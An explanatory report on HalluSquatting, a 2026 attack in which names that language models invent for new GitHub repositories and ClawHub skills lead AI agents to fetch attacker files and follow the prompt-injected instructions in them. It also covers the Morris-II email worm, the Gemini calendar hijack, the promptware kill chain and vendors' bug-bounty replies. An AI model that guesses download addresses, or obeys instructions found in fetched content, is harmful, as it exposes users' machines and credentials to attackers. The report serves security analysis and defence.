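# HalluSquatting: how names invented by AI models can lead agents to run malicious code

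## What was disclosed, and how AI agents fetch software by name

HalluSquatting is an attack on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search or a command line. When a user asks an agent to fetch software, the model sometimes produces a wrong name for it. An attacker who has already registered that name controls what the agent downloads. The term combines "hallucination", a plausible but false output of a language model, with "squatting", registering a name in the hope that people looking for something else will land on it.

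Spira, Cohen, Feldman, Bitton, Wool and Nassi, of Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, described the attack on 8 July 2026 in the paper *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. They report that language models invent names for popular new software so predictably that an attacker can claim a likely wrong name in advance. They also report that agents which fetched planted content then ran the researchers' commands. They argue that an attacker could use this to assemble a botnet, a large set of compromised machines under one person's control. They told the affected companies before publishing and withheld some details that an attacker could have copied.

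The security press covered the story within days, partly because the error rates were so high. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) gave rates of up to 85% for requests to download a project and 100% for requests to install an add-on, but cautioned that these were peaks. Tom's Hardware's *New hack exploits AI hallucinations to trick agents into running malicious code* (2026) appeared a day after the disclosure, with a headline that said the weakness was in "every available model". The general business press followed, and Business Standard's *What is AI squatting?* explained the attack alongside a related trick with invented web addresses. The team's record probably helped too, as Nassi's group had earlier built an email worm that spreads through AI assistants and a calendar invitation that hijacked Google's Gemini.

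Some of the coverage ran ahead of the evidence. The OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's public monitor of AI incidents, carries an AI-written label that classes the disclosure as an incident with realised harm, as opposed to a mere hazard. The researchers reported only controlled tests, and no victims. (The monitor itself warns readers not to take its entries as the official view of the OECD.)

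### From a request to a download

The researchers tested coding assistants, which help people write and run software, and personal assistants, which do general tasks on a user's own machine. The coding assistants included Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The personal assistants were OpenClaw and two related programs, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw.

Suppose a developer hears about a new project on GitHub, a site that hosts code, and tells a coding assistant to clone it. Cloning copies the project's repository, the folder that holds all its code, to the developer's computer. Every repository on GitHub has an address made up of the name of the account that owns it, followed by the name of the project. For example, the core of the Linux operating system is at torvalds/linux, under the account of its creator, Linus Torvalds. Any number of accounts can have a repository called "linux",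 and only the owner's name tells them apart.

When people ask an agent to clone a project, they seldom name its owner. The clone command needs the full address, which includes the owner's name, so the agent has to supply it. The agent can search the web or ask the user, or the language model can write the whole command itself, generating an owner's name as it would any other word. The agent then passes the command to the command line, and the computer fetches whatever is at that address. If something is there, the command succeeds without an error message.

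The result of a wrong guess depends on who holds the name. Often it belongs to an existing account unrelated to the project, and the command either fails or downloads the wrong code. Sometimes nobody holds the name, which makes it registrable, meaning that anyone can open an account under it and create a repository with the project's name. Once someone does, the same mistake that used to cause an error and a short delay leads the agent to download a stranger's files.

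### Why the model fills the gap with a guess

Language models learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and some facts are much harder to learn that way than others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows consistent patterns, with a pet's birthday, which follows none. Spelling mistakes therefore disappear as models grow, but a model can't work out a birthday that didn't appear often enough in its training text.

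As with the birthday, a model usually can't infer who owns a repository. It may be able to when the project is a company's product, since these often sit under the company's own account. But plenty of new projects belong to individuals whose account names bear no relation to what they have made. The model has seen many repository addresses and learned their form very well, so its output looks like a proper address whether or not the owner is right.

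This explains the error, but not why the model answers instead of admitting it doesn't know. OpenAI blames the way developers grade their models. Most tests count only correct answers, so a model can score better by guessing than by saying "I don't know". The company compares two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and got almost as many right (22%), but far fewer wrong (26%). To that extent, guessing is a result of training that developers can reduce.

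Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests when a model will make up an answer instead of declining. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. An internal circuit produces a statement that the model lacks the information, unless a second signal, which responds to familiar names, switches the circuit off. This signal fires for a famous basketball player, and the model answers correctly, but it does not fire for an unknown name, so the model declines. If the model recognises a name but has no facts about it, the signal can still fire, and the model then makes up an answer. New software often has a name built from familiar words, so it could well trigger the same error. This is an extrapolation, since Anthropic's examples concern questions about people, not download commands.

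A project's age matters because models have a training cutoff, which *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the latest date represented in a model's training data. A project that has been public for ten years appears in tutorials, forum answers and other projects' instructions, very often with its full address, while one released after the cutoff doesn't appear in the training data at all. In the HalluSquatting tests, Tom's Hardware reported, the models rarely got the address wrong for projects from 2019 or earlier and usually got it wrong for projects from 2025. The projects in highest demand tend to be new, so models are more likely to get their addresses wrong.

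Some models mostly decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff, but others keep answering. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 on events up to late 2024. Its scores then dropped, and it declined 77% of the later questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at its own cutoff but declined only 32% of the later questions, so it attempted most of them even though its answers were nearly worthless. Asking a model when its knowledge ends is also unreliable. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B was off by about two years.

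HalluSquatting relies on addresses that a model invents, but a model may also give a wrong address because its information is out of date. Projects change owners and names, so an address that was correct when the training data was gathered may no longer be. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge* treats these outdated answers separately from confabulated ones, which were never true.

### Skills, marketplaces and open registration

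Personal assistants also have to fill in missing information when they install a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that equips an agent for a new task. OpenClaw and related assistants get their skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where the researchers counted more than 56,000. Each skill has a display name for people to read and a separate identifier that the install command needs. The user gives the display name, and the assistant has to work out the identifier. When the two differ, the assistant may produce an identifier that no skill uses.

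GitHub and ClawHub let people publish under any unclaimed name without first proving a connection to a similarly named project. This makes it easy for newcomers to share their work, but also for squatters to claim names. Business Standard recounts that, long before AI agents, attackers registered misspelt versions of popular web addresses to catch people who mistyped them. HalluSquatting relies on a model's error instead of a person's typing error. This gives attackers an advantage because people mistype names in many different ways, whereas the researchers found that models from different companies repeatedly produced the same wrong name.

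### From planted text to a compromised machine

Prompt injection turns a wrong download from a nuisance into an attack. It means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI follows someone else's instructions. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a downloaded file as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's authority from the file's. Software projects are well suited to this attack because they normally include a file explaining how to install and run them, and users usually want a coding assistant to read that file and follow it.

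Earlier attacks of this sort mostly needed a way to put text in front of a chosen victim. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* mentions emails, logs, comments and messaging notifications. In HalluSquatting, the victim's agent retrieves the text itself, so the attacker sends nothing to anyone. The researchers class the attack as promptware, their term for prompt injection that works in several steps, as malware does.

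How much damage follows depends on the agent's tools. A chatbot that has only words to work with can be misled into a bad answer. An agent with a command line can install programs, read files and send them elsewhere, so whoever controls its instructions has remote code execution: the ability to run commands of their choice on another person's machine. Tom's Hardware lists stolen passwords and hidden cryptocurrency mining among the possible results. In a company the damage need not stop at one computer. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) concerns a different flaw, in the way agents update their plugins, but the stakes are much the same: according to AIR, the firm that found it, an attacker could gain the same reach into a company's systems and data as the employee running the agent. (Google's answer to that flaw was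 to deprecate Gemini CLI, one of the tools in the HalluSquatting tests, without patching it.)

The Hacker News explains that, by default, these agents ask the user before they run a command. Many also offer a mode that skips this step, for people who would rather not approve each command in a long task. Even on default settings, some agents run certain commands without asking.

An attacker might build the botnet in the paper's title by repeating this attack on many machines. The planted instructions would have each agent install a bot, a small program that waits for orders, after which the AI would no longer be involved. Attackers commonly use botnets to flood a website or network with traffic until it fails. One called Aisuru reached 31.4 terabits per second in a single attack, according to a Netscout engineer quoted in ITWeb's *AI superpowers DDOS attacks*. Botnet builders have usually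 relied on weak passwords or on malware that copies itself from device to device, but HalluSquatting would need neither. The researchers showed individual agents running planted commands but did not build a botnet. Because many people ask for popular software, they inferred that the attack could reach enough machines to form one.

### The points in dispute

None of the companies that answered the researchers denied that models invent names. The disagreements are about what follows from this, starting with how general the weakness is. The headline about every available model describes language models answering from memory, but an agent can search before installing, which Tom's Hardware itself calls the most effective remedy. How general the weakness is therefore depends largely on how often agents in ordinary use skip the search, and for which projects.

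It is also debatable how often a wrong download leads to code running. Cloning a repository copies files without executing them, so the agent must still read the planted text and act on it. If the agent asks for approval first, the attack also requires the user to have turned off approval requests or to approve without suspicion. But the researchers found that Cline's default settings approved Python commands automatically. They got their commands to run on every agent they attacked, but they used machines they controlled and content that no marketplace had screened for malice.

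Security researchers already used the term slopsquatting for registering software package names that AI models invent. The Hacker News describes HalluSquatting as a new combination of old parts, because the planted text hijacks the agent that fetches it, whereas a slopsquatted package ends up in the program a developer is writing.

The most consequential dispute is over who should act. The model's maker could train it to decline, the agent's developer could force a search, the marketplace could restrict who may claim a name, and the user could keep approvals switched on. The researchers direct their recommendations mainly at agent developers and marketplaces. Several of the companies replied that the report was outside the scope of their security programmes because the fault lay in model behaviour or in a user's decision to trust what the agent had fetched.

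## The researchers' case: one invented name can reach many machines

The HalluSquatting team assumes an attacker who doesn't know who the victims are, can't contact them directly, and can only open an account on GitHub or ClawHub and publish something, as any member of the public can. Security researchers call such a set of assumptions a threat model. The team thinks this attacker could still take over large numbers of agents, because the agents' own mistakes lead them to what the attacker has published.

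### Pushed and pulled text

The team sorts prompt injection attacks by how the injected text reaches an agent. In a pushed attack, the attacker sends the text to a chosen person, for instance in an email or calendar invitation. In a pulled attack, the attacker puts it somewhere public, such as a web page, and waits for agents to fetch it.

Pushed attacks are fairly reliable because emails and invitations usually reach the victim's account without the victim doing anything. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that an attacker could put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation and wait for the victim to ask Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming meetings. The assistant then read the title and followed the instructions. Their 14 scenarios included opening the windows of the victim's flat, switching on the boiler and streaming the victim's video over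 Zoom. The attacker needed to know little more than the victim's email address.

Another pushed attack spread by itself. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm called Morris-II for email assistants that look up old messages when they draft new ones. The planted email contains text that gets the model to accept what follows, an order to copy the message into whatever the model writes, and a harmful task, such as collecting private details from other emails. The assistant stores the email, later retrieves it while drafting a reply, and copies it into that reply. The next person's assistant may then do the same.

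In tests on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, the worm compromised about one new assistant for every five emails generated. At that rate, it would grow as long as each compromised assistant wrote more than five emails to users of the same kind of assistant who did not yet have the worm. The researchers tested it only on an assistant they had written themselves, to avoid releasing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore counts Morris-II as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm observed on public email systems. The team presented a later version at CCS, a computer security conference, in 2025.

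Pulled attacks scale better in principle, because a single poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). They had looked less dangerous because it is hard to get applications to retrieve the page. Attackers can't easily alter the big news sites that agents read all the time, and hardly anyone's agent will visit a page the attacker controls.

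HalluSquatting gets round this by exploiting the popularity of a genuine project without altering it. The project keeps attracting requests, and the model's errors divert some of them to the attacker's files. In 2025, Nassi and his co-authors predicted similar untargeted attacks that would work as "digital mines", such as a fake restaurant listing on Google Maps that catches any assistant looking for somewhere to eat nearby.

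Pushed attacks can also reach many people, so the contrast between push and pull is less sharp than the team now makes it. In the calendar study, Nassi and colleagues rated the extra effort of scaling up as negligible, since the attacker need only send more invitations. With a pulled attack, however, the attacker doesn't have to compile a list of addresses, and there is no message for a mail provider to block. Pulled attacks may also be harder to defend against. After the team reported the calendar attack, Google could add confirmation prompts, stricter handling of links and a filter for malicious instructions because it ran both the assistant and the calendar, whereas a pulled attack may involve one company's model, another's agent and a third's hosting site.

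HalluSquatting is entirely a pull attack under the team's definitions, though TechRadar's *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* describes it as a combination of push and pull.

### From request to bot

The attacker first registers a wrong name that models tend to produce and stores instructions there. When a user later asks for the project or skill, the agent's language model plans the steps and the tools to use, and puts the wrong name in the plan. The agent then downloads and reads the attacker's files, which adds the planted instructions to the model's context (the text it is working from), alongside the user's request. The model follows the instructions, and the agent carries them out with its command line.

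Brodt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on HalluSquatting, divide promptware attacks into a seven-stage "kill chain". This is a security term for the steps of an attack, each of which gives the defender a chance to intervene. Not every attack uses every stage, and in HalluSquatting, ordinary malware can carry out several of them.

| Stage | What happens | In HalluSquatting |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | The agent downloads and reads the attacker's files |
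| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training to refuse | Sometimes unnecessary |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model look for useful files and tools | Optional |
| Persistence | The attacker's hold survives into later sessions | An installed skill or bot stays on the machine |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | The bot receives them without the AI |
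| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs, users or machines | Not required |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The agent runs a command, for example to install a bot |

An attacker sometimes doesn't need privilege escalation because, as Brodt and colleagues observe, there is no refusal to overcome if the planted text contains instructions the model would follow anyway. Coding assistants fit this case well because people use them to set up software, and a command that looks like part of the setup may not arouse suspicion.

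The order of events also differs from the table, because the agent's last act is to run a command, and the bot starts receiving commands only after that. Brodt and colleagues describe this as one chain starting another, since the attacker can switch to conventional malware once promptware achieves remote code execution. The HalluSquatting team therefore answers "yes and no" when asked whether their attack is promptware.

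Brodt and colleagues applied their scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 went beyond three stages. In their table, 22 of the 36 reached four or five stages (their abstract gives 21), and none reached six. Seven of the 21 most recent cases involved coding assistants. HalluSquatting is simpler than some of these attacks, but it offers a way to carry out the first stage on a large scale, by getting the same text into many agents at once.

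### Why new and popular projects

The team describes the reach of a planted repository or skill as a product of how many people ask for the genuine one and how often models get its name wrong. Usually one is high when the other is low, because models know the addresses of famous old projects and few people ask for obscure new ones. Both are high for projects that have just become popular. In the team's tests, models working from memory gave a wrong address in about 92% of requests for projects from 2025, compared with about 1% for old ones.

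The team uses two terms for the overlap between different models' errors. "Transferable" means that the most frequent wrong names recur in models from different companies and in the agents that use those models, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model a victim has. The team calls a name "universal" if it scores well on average across all the models they tested, and calls the attack universal because it worked on every agent they tried it on.

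In the full test with one project, the six coding assistants fetched the team's copy in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant. The names that different models invent also overlap only partly. Across ten recent projects, the team estimated that registering the top-ranked name would catch between 9% and 35% of the wrong addresses. That is a striking overlap for an invented name, but an attacker who registered only that name would still miss most of the errors. For some projects, an existing account already held the top-ranked name.

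### The comparison with Mirai

To show why an attacker might want to build a botnet this way, the researchers compare the method with Mirai, a botnet that overwhelmed several prominent websites and internet companies with traffic in late 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces Mirai's growth over seven months to a peak of 600,000 infections, mainly of devices such as cameras and routers. Mirai scanned the internet for these devices and logged in to them using insecure default passwords.

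Some users let their agents run commands without asking, a lapse similar to camera owners leaving the factory password in place. HalluSquatting benefits from this lapse, though it does not need a weak password.

The team also points out that firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network, don't look for prompt injection. To a firewall, the download is much like any other a developer makes. The attacker loses this advantage once the bot is on the machine, because it is then ordinary malware and security software can look for its files and traffic.

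Mirai's code ran on Linux devices, so its victims were also fairly similar. Planted instructions can be in plain language, which an agent on Windows, macOS or Linux can turn into suitable commands. The team therefore expects a more varied botnet, though the attacker would still have to supply a bot that runs on each system. The machines could also be more useful to an attacker than Mirai's, which were some of the least powerful devices on the internet, because a developer's computer often holds passwords and access keys. Brodt and colleagues cite access to such credentials as one reason attacks increasingly focus on coding assistants.

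The weakest part of the comparison with Mirai is the claim that HalluSquatting does not need to spread from machine to machine. This makes the attack simpler, but Mirai grew so fast because every device it infected could help find the next one. A machine compromised through HalluSquatting would not do this, so the botnet would grow only as fast as people asked their agents for the chosen projects. An attacker could perhaps add a way to spread. Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration called AgentHopper that moved between coding assistants through code repositories, but the HalluSquatting team did not test anything of the kind.

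### The missing number

How large could such a botnet become? For one planted name, the expected number of compromised machines is roughly

N × e × r × p

Here N is the number of machines on which someone asks an agent for the project without giving its full address, and e is the share of those requests that produce a wrong name. The term r is the share of wrong names that match the one the attacker holds, and p is the share of downloads after which the planted instructions run. If somebody else already owns a name, the attacker can't register it, so r is zero for that name.

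The team has test results for e, r and p, but none for N, so their case for a botnet assumes that popular projects attract enough requests of the right kind. That assumption is reasonable, but the number of requests matters. Coding assistants fetched the planted copy in 20% to 65% of trials, which corresponds to e × r. Even if every download led to an infection, an attacker would need between about 920,000 and 3 million such requests, each from a different machine, to match Mirai at its peak. The project in that test had about 24,600 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Plenty of people use software without starring it, but the attacker would still need about 40 to 120 requests per star, all of them through agents.

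An attacker could reach more machines by planting names for many projects, and a botnet doesn't have to be as big as Mirai to do damage. At the same rates, 10,000 requests would produce 2,000 to 6,500 downloads. If many of those were on developers' machines, the passwords alone could make the effort worthwhile. A small botnet of valuable machines is therefore much more plausible than a new Mirai.

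Even the smaller figure depends on which agents people use. Four of the six models that the team ran in Cursor's command-line tool usually searched the web before cloning, and their error rates on recent projects were only 1.5% to 8%. With agents like those, 10,000 requests would produce at most 800 wrong names, and the attacker would control only some of them. Multiplying a project's total demand by the study's highest error rate would therefore exaggerate the danger, unless the most error-prone agents were also the most popular. The danger may also shrink over time, because interest in a new project may fade and later models may learn its correct address.

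The researchers nevertheless regard their results as a lower bound. They tested two kinds of agent and two hosting platforms, and expect other programs with command-line access to be vulnerable. Some of their planted instructions were deliberately crude and still worked, so a determined attacker could presumably do better. This is a fair point about attackers' skill, but defences also improve. On one project, a January 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool gave a wrong address in 65% to 75% of runs. An April version did so in about 6% of runs when given a plain request to clone the project, but still in 90% when the request was worded differently. The experiments also didn't test the platforms' malware checks, because the team never published the harmful versions of its files.

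That precaution also limited what they could learn about N. They put a harmless copy of the test project on GitHub under the wrong name, made it private between experiments and deleted it at the end. Leaving it public for longer might have shown how many strangers' agents would reach it, but it would also have misdirected them. Companies could estimate N with less risk. GitHub could look for requests to addresses that don't exist, and the developers of coding assistants could check how often their products make such requests.

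## The companies' case: model error and user trust, not a product flaw

GitHub, which is well placed to count requests for addresses that don't exist, gave the researchers the earliest reply on record. On 4 February 2026, it told them that their report "does not present a security risk". Nine more companies and projects had replied by 23 May, and all ten replies are in an appendix to the paper. Six of the ten rejected the report as outside the scope of their security programmes.

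| Company or project | What it provides | Replied in 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code hosting | 4 February | Out of scope |
| Cursor | Coding assistant | 23 March | Out of scope |
| OpenAI | Models | 6 May | Out of scope |
| OpenClaw | Personal assistant | 6 May | Out of scope |
| Anthropic | Models | 7 May | Out of scope |
| xAI | Models | 7 May | Out of scope |
| NanoClaw | Personal assistant | 23 May | Works as designed |
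| Cline | Coding assistant | 4 March | Would consider warnings or other safeguards |
| ClawHub | Skill marketplace | 16 May | Accepted the risk, considering changes |
| Google | Models and Gemini CLI | 22 April | Passed to a product team |

The team also wrote to ZeroClaw on 15 May and was still waiting for a reply when it finished the list.

### What a bug bounty covers

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in a company's products and report them privately. The company publishes rules on which products count, which findings it won't pay for and how much it pays for the rest. For reports made since 27 July, GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) sets the public programme's rates at $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Someone has to check every report, so companies also use the rules to limit how many they receive. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes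 a sharp rise in reports that show no real security impact, and says some other programmes have shut down.

A refusal under these rules means that the company won't pay for the report, but the problem may still be harmful. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* excludes findings where the feature works as intended or where GitHub accepts a low risk in exchange for convenience. Several of the excluded practices can hurt people. For example, anyone can label their code with another person's email address, so that GitHub shows that person as its author. GitHub won't pay for reports of this, but it treats impersonation as serious abuse and asks victims to contact its support staff.

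GitHub's reply to the HalluSquatting team ruled on whether the issue was in scope and also said there was no security risk. The scope ruling follows from GitHub's rules, but the claim of no risk is hard to take literally, because in the same message GitHub describes "a risk arising from LLM hallucinations" and from the way agents behave. GitHub presumably meant that the risk did not come from its own site.

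### The model's mistake and the user's choice

The three model makers treated the wrong name as a fault in a model's output, which their security bounties exclude. OpenAI said it rewards reports about the content of prompts and responses only if they also show a verifiable effect on the security of a service its programme covers. Anthropic added that the agents in the tests belonged to other companies and that its policy excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a name that other software relies on. It suggested a separate address for reports about model behaviour. The team wrote there but had received no reply when it finished the appendix. xAI referred the team to its safety staff, who answered on 19 May with what reads like a standard acknowledgement.

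OpenAI's refusal was consistent with the rules of a second bounty programme that it had opened six weeks earlier. OpenAI (2026) created that programme for safety problems that don't qualify as conventional security flaws. One category is text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information, which fairly describes what happens after a HalluSquatting download. However, the programme covers only OpenAI's own products, and the hijack has to work at least half the time. The team had tested OpenAI's models only on their own or inside other companies' agents, such as Cursor and OpenClaw. The same attack on one of OpenAI's own agents might have qualified.

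Cursor and OpenClaw put the responsibility on the user. Cursor's bounty excludes cases where someone asks the AI to run untrusted instructions, and Cursor said this includes asking it to clone an untrusted repository. OpenClaw's security policy treats the person running the assistant as a trusted operator and any skill that person installs as trusted. If a skill turns out to be malicious, OpenClaw attributes the harm to the decision to install it. It counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the attack also gets past a separate barrier, such as an approval step or a list of permitted actions.

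NanoClaw said that its product had worked as designed. It runs each agent in a container, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach on the rest of the machine. Its developers assume that anyone who gets access to an agent can take everything in that agent's environment, so they saw the team's results as further evidence that the container is necessary. GitHub reasons similarly about Dependabot, its tool for updating a project's packages. It lets Dependabot's update jobs run any code inside a sandbox and pays only for reports of ways to escape it.

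The container protects the rest of the user's computer, but it gives less protection to whatever the user has given the agent. NanoClaw described the data theft as contained, although data that reach an attacker have left the container. A bot inside a container can also send traffic to a website if the container has an internet connection. NanoClaw's answer therefore addresses the takeover of a machine, but not much of the botnet argument.

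### The companies that did not refuse

Cline said that hallucination and prompt injection are risks of any use of language models, and that it would consider adding warnings or other safeguards. Google filed a bug with the team responsible for the product and promised to tell the researchers whether the bug would be fixed.

ClawHub gave the most detailed answer. It agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk, a danger introduced by the outside components a program uses. It said an assistant's developer should fix cases where the assistant turns a request into the wrong identifier, but that ClawHub would be at fault if a malicious skill got past its reviews and scans. It also said that registering a name was not enough for an attack because those checks would block a harmful release. The team published only harmless copies, so it did not test this claim.

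The division is less clear than ClawHub suggests, because the team traces some of the wrong identifiers to the wording of ClawHub's own installation guide, which assistants read before they install anything. ClawHub was considering reserving high-risk alternative names and checking new skills more strictly for names close to existing ones. It was also considering having assistants search for a skill and verify its details before installing it. ClawHub runs a marketplace with open registration and could have given GitHub's answer, so its willingness to consider changes weakens the idea that a platform has no part in the problem.

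### What the companies get right

In *Raising the bar*, GitHub says that it hosts more than 600 million repositories, that some are malicious, and that users have to judge which ones to trust. It scans for malicious content and removes it, but does not promise that everything left is safe. It declines reports about malicious content in a cloned repository on the grounds that "Cloning is an act of trust". GitHub defines a security flaw as a way past a barrier it maintains, such as a way to read someone's private files. HalluSquatting doesn't get past a barrier, because the attacker uses the site as any new user does.

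It is also hard to say which registrations GitHub should have refused. Many repositories share a name, often because people copy a project to change it. A newcomer who takes a name like a known project's may be an impostor, a fan or one of its authors, and GitHub can't tell which from the name alone.

The team's own results support GitHub's view of what causes the error. How often a request went wrong depended on the model, the wording of the request and, above all, whether the agent searched first, while GitHub worked the same way throughout. An agent's developer, unlike GitHub, can make it search before every download.

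Model makers can make a similar defence. They can train a model to admit that it doesn't know a new project's address, but the model needs a search tool to find the right one, and the agent's developer usually decides when that tool is used. This defence helps Cursor and OpenClaw much less, because they make the agents.

### A user who asked for something else

The argument from user trust applies when someone chooses a stranger's repository and tells an agent to run it. In the HalluSquatting tests, the user asked for a well-known project and the agent chose a stranger's repository instead. Cursor replied as if the user had asked for an untrusted repository, but its own product supplied the wrong address. OpenClaw's trusted operator also asked for a real skill, not the attacker's.

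GitHub's published position leaves some room for this objection. GitHub places responsibility on users when the victim has to "actively seek out and engage with" an attacker's content. It also invites reports of attacks that get round a security control without requiring users to trust malicious content. HalluSquatting's victims never decided to trust the attacker, but the attack still doesn't qualify because there is no security control at that point for it to get round.

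If an agent displays the clone command and the user approves it, the user has at least seen the address. When a user accepts a change from Copilot or runs the result, GitHub considers what follows the user's decision, and a report qualifies only if Copilot skipped a confirmation it normally requires. That is reasonable for a code change, which the user can read. It is less reasonable for an address, because the user didn't give the owner's name and quite possibly didn't know it. The user makes no decision if the default settings skip the prompt, as Cline's did for Python commands.

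Some of the same companies had already fixed a closely related problem. In *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* (2026), the security company Koi describes how it found AI coding tools recommending extensions whose names nobody had claimed on OpenVSX, a marketplace for code editor add-ons. An attacker could have claimed one of the names and published malware under it. Google closed the report as "Won't Fix" at least twice, then accepted it the day after Koi explained again that the attacker needed only their own account and that every user was affected. Cursor had fixed its product by 1 December 2025. Windsurf never responded. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs OpenVSX, checked the names and added protections across the marketplace.

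In both cases, a coding tool sends its user to a name that nobody owns, and an attacker only has to register it. The user trusts the tool in the same way each time. But Koi's names were in a configuration file that a developer could edit, whereas HalluSquatting's names are generated by a model that may give a different one on each run. This makes the fault harder to fix, but the user still isn't to blame for it. Cursor could reasonably have said that it had no simple remedy. Instead, it said that the user had asked for something untrusted, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier fix.

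### When GitHub's own check trusted a name

A flaw in npm, the JavaScript package registry that GitHub owns, is a test of GitHub's position. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* explains that Trusted Publishing lets a package's maintainer specify a GitHub repository that may release new versions, so the maintainer doesn't have to keep a long-lived access key. npm recorded that repository only by its address. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, anyone could register the old address and publish a new version of the package.

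The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads, and carried out the full attack on a package of its own. GitHub could have prevented this with the permanent ID numbers it gives every repository and owner, which don't change when names do. It was already sending both numbers to npm, but npm didn't check them.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026. GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced a fix on 2 October. npm now ties the permission to the repository's permanent identity the first time the maintainer publishes with it, and an unused permission expires after 48 hours. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

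The attack on npm begins with registering an available name, which GitHub had called expected behaviour in February. GitHub accepted Bloom's report because the name then let a stranger's repository pass a check that was supposed to let only the maintainer's repository publish. In HalluSquatting, a model makes the false connection between the name and the project, and GitHub never confirms it. So GitHub's February position still holds. GitHub is responsible for its own systems when they rely on a name, but not for other people's.

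GitHub already withholds some free names, according to Help Net Security, so the broader claim that such names are no concern of the platform does not hold up. When an owner renames or deletes an account, GitHub retires the address of any repository that people cloned more than 100 times in the previous week. This protects people who still use the old address, even though GitHub could say that they are also responsible for what they clone. The rule doesn't cover invented addresses, which never belonged to a real project. But GitHub could apply the same reasoning to a nonexistent address that agents keep requesting, if it acted before an attacker noticed.

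Bloom's figures also make it harder to argue that users deliberately choose every download. Bloom monitors dozens of organisations and estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer. Someone who leaves that many installations to an agent has decided to trust the agent, but probably hasn't considered whether to trust each publisher.

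### Whom the team told, and when

Researchers usually warn affected companies before publishing an attack, to give them time to fix the problem. The HalluSquatting team says it warned the application vendors, model providers and marketplaces concerned before publication, and SecurityWeek repeated this. The paper's appendix only partly supports the claim. After the companies' replies, it lists Windsurf and Copilot, two of the six coding assistants the team attacked, among the vendors the team still intended to inform, along with other model makers that it doesn't name.

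The team may well have told the two vendors later. The last reply in the appendix dates from 23 May, more than six weeks before publication on 8 July. The text opens by naming four companies that the team had informed but then prints replies from ten, which suggests that it was updated piecemeal. An out-of-date sentence is therefore a plausible explanation. But the paper doesn't say when the team contacted either vendor, so readers have only the team's word that it told them in time.

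GitHub's February reply doesn't settle the matter for Copilot, because it dealt with the hosting site. The team tested Copilot Chat, and GitHub sends reports about the version for the Visual Studio Code editor to Microsoft, which owns and maintains that version. Windsurf ignored Koi, but it may not have received the HalluSquatting report before the appendix was complete, so counting its silence as a refusal would also be unfair.

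None of the companies appears to have commented further in public on HalluSquatting since July or announced a change in response to it. GitHub's new bounty rules deal with the number and quality of reports in general. It now limits researchers without a track record to a few submissions on its public programme, and pays more to an invited group with a history of good findings. A report that leads GitHub to improve its code or documentation but doesn't show a significant security impact earns branded merchandise instead of money.

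## Does it affect every available model? Tests with code repositories

Tom's Hardware made the broadest claim about HalluSquatting in a headline that placed the weakness in "every available model". It did not attribute the claim to the researchers. In the article, it also described every model as "widely affected", up to and including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, again without citing a source.

The researchers call the attack universal in reference to the agents they tried, not to every model. But they also trace the errors to biases inherent in the models, so the headline exaggerates a view they do hold. Other outlets described the tests more accurately. Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026) counted products, not models, and the Russian security magazine Xakep named the six models.

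All six of those models gave mostly wrong addresses for new projects when they had to answer from memory. However, an attacker could have registered only a minority of the addresses they gave. Some of the models also made hardly any mistakes when used in a product that let them search the web.

### Six models answering from memory

The team sent its requests through each company's API, the interface that programs use to query a model. This bypassed the coding assistant and its tools, so the model couldn't look anything up. Each request gave a project's name but not its owner, and asked the model to print the command for cloning it.

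Ten of the 15 projects were popular ones from 2025, and the other five were much older. The team sent each model 100 requests per project and collected 9,000 answers, 6,000 of them about the recent projects. They then compared the answers with GitHub's records.

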